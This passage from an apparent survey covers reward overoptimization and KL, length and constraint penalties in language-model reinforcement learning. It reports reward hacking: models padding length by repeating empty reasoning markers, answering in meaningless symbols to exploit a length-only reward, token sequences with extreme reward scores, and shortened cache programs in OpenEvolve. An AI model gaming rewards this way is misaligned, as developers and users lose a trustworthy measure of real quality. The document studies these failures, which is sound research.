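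If the trouble starts when the proxy score gets too high, one could constrain the score itself. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, did this while training GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other whether the intent matched. They first trained without a KL penalty to find the reward levels beyond which a separate evaluation score fell. Then they reversed the usual roles of reward and KL by minimising KL subject to both rewards reaching those levels, with learned Lagrange multipliers as the weights.

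Their best version kept both rewards at the thresholds. Over five runs, it got a better evaluation score than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, and it held up better when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds 10 per cent higher or lower gave worse results. This constraint measures something much closer to the actual failure than KL does, but finding the thresholds requires access to the true measure of quality, which in this study was an average of automatic text metrics, not human ratings.

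### Rare answers with enormous scores

In the worked example, the reward error was limited to 10 points. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider errors with no such limit. The result depends on whether the error distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose scores are heavy-tailed, so that an answer from the reference model has a 1/t² chance of scoring above t. If the trained model raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to 1 per cent, the average reward rises by at least about 10 points and the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000,000 to 0.001 per cent adds as much reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. The model can thus gain any amount of reward with almost no KL divergence, while nearly all its answers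 stay as they were.

If the chance of scoring above t is e^(−t) instead, which is light-tailed, an extra 10 points requires at least 7.6 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, lowering β towards zero raises true quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper bound. Independence is a strong assumption, and Gao and colleagues point out that simple independent noise could not have made their gold scores fall.

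Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1 per cent of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The theoretical failure is therefore unlikely with these two models, but a future reward source could have heavier tails. In that case, Kwa and colleagues think that capping KL or steering it to a target would probably not help, but that a bounded reward would.

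### Training without the penalty

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, and many have then dropped the KL term. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that a penalty on distance from the starting model is unnecessary because a model has to move far from that point as it learns to reason at length. The reward in DAPO training is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise.

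With the system, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 50 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. It scored 30 per cent with a basic version of GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same question. The paper credits the gain to five other changes and does not test removing the KL term separately. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found only small differences. But in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without the term easily collapsed, and a β of just 0.0001 prevented this.

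The KL term may still be useful when the checker is perfect. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by method A 30 per cent of the time, by method B 10 per cent of the time, and fails otherwise. With a reward of 1 for success and β = 0.1, the formula gives almost no failures and keeps A and B at three to one. With β = 0, always using A earns the same reward as any mixture of A and B, so the model can stop using B without losing reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites growing evidence that models trained on such rewards lose variety. Compared with the base model, they answer more questions correctly on the first attempt but sometimes solve fewer when given many attempts. The paper recommends thinking of KL control as matching a target distribution rather than as a reward with a penalty.

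### Penalties on length

Reasoning models often produce more text than a task requires, and developers penalise the excess. These length penalties resemble those in evolutionary algorithms much more closely than the KL term does, because the number of tokens over budget is what the user wants to limit.

*DAPO* uses a fixed penalty on answer length. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 and stays there, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens receives a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the penalty weight during training with a Lagrangian update like those in the previous section. Its first version also rewarded answers for being under the length budget, and the model's answers became extremely short. The final version penalizes only the length over budget, like an exterior penalty.

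Liu and colleagues also cap the weight. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens is 100 per cent over budget and earns 1 minus the weight. If the weight were above 1, this correct answer would score less than a short wrong answer, which earns 0. With the cap, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 52 per cent fewer tokens on four mathematics tests, and its average accuracy fell from 51.06 to 50.28 per cent.

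Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, compared a fixed weight with an adaptive one that started at the same value. They trained without a KL term. The table gives the change from the original model, averaged over four mathematics tests:

| Model and target length | Fixed weight | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | −1.6 points, 58% shorter | +0.8 points, 63% shorter |
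| 4 billion parameters, 12,000 tokens | −2.1 points, 18% shorter | −1.0 points, 26% shorter |
| 4 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | −5.7 points, 38% shorter | −5.5 points, 38% shorter |

Adapting the weight helped in the first two cases and made almost no difference in the third. Each comparison used only one fixed weight, so a better-tuned fixed weight might have performed as well as the adaptive one.

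A single budget applies equally to easy and hard questions. In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) instead make the penalty heavier on questions the model usually answers correctly. This halved the number of tokens without a significant loss of accuracy, and more of the remaining tokens went to difficult questions.

Length can also be the wrong thing to measure. In the visual-spatial study, the model sometimes left the reasoning part of its response empty, so the researchers added a reward for length. Some responses then repeated the empty reasoning and answer markers, which added length but no reasoning.

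### Evolution strategies on a language model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained language models with an evolution strategy instead of gradients. In each generation, the algorithm makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to all of each copy's parameters, and measures each copy's reward. It then moves the model towards the noise in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in copies that scored below.

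One test rewarded a model of 7 billion parameters only for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. Asked for a primary colour, it would earn full marks for "Red" or for any three characters. Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times and left runs that exploited the reward out of the averages:

| Method | β | Reward | KL | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.86 | in some runs |
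| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 | none |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 | none |
| Evolution strategy, smaller steps | no penalty | 0.889 | 0.27 | none |
| Evolution strategy, larger steps | no penalty | 0.919 | 0.81 | none |

With GRPO, a small β did not stop the model from answering in meaningless symbols, but a slightly larger one did. The evolution strategy produced no such answers even without a KL penalty, and its models stayed closer to the original. GRPO runs with a larger β didn't reliably have a lower KL, but KL varied widely between runs, and the averages exclude the runs that went wrong.

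Qiu and colleagues argue that the evolution strategy is less prone to reward hacking because it improves the average reward of many noisy copies of a model. A trick that works only at one exact setting of the parameters fails in most of the copies, so it adds little to that average. They call this the main reason, but add that the mechanisms behind the differences still need to be characterised. A trick that survives the noise would presumably still spread, as the shortened cache programs did in OpenEvolve. The evidence on reward hacking comes from one model and one task, and the reward in that task did not measure whether an answer was correct. Adding correctness to the reward would address that fault directly with either method.
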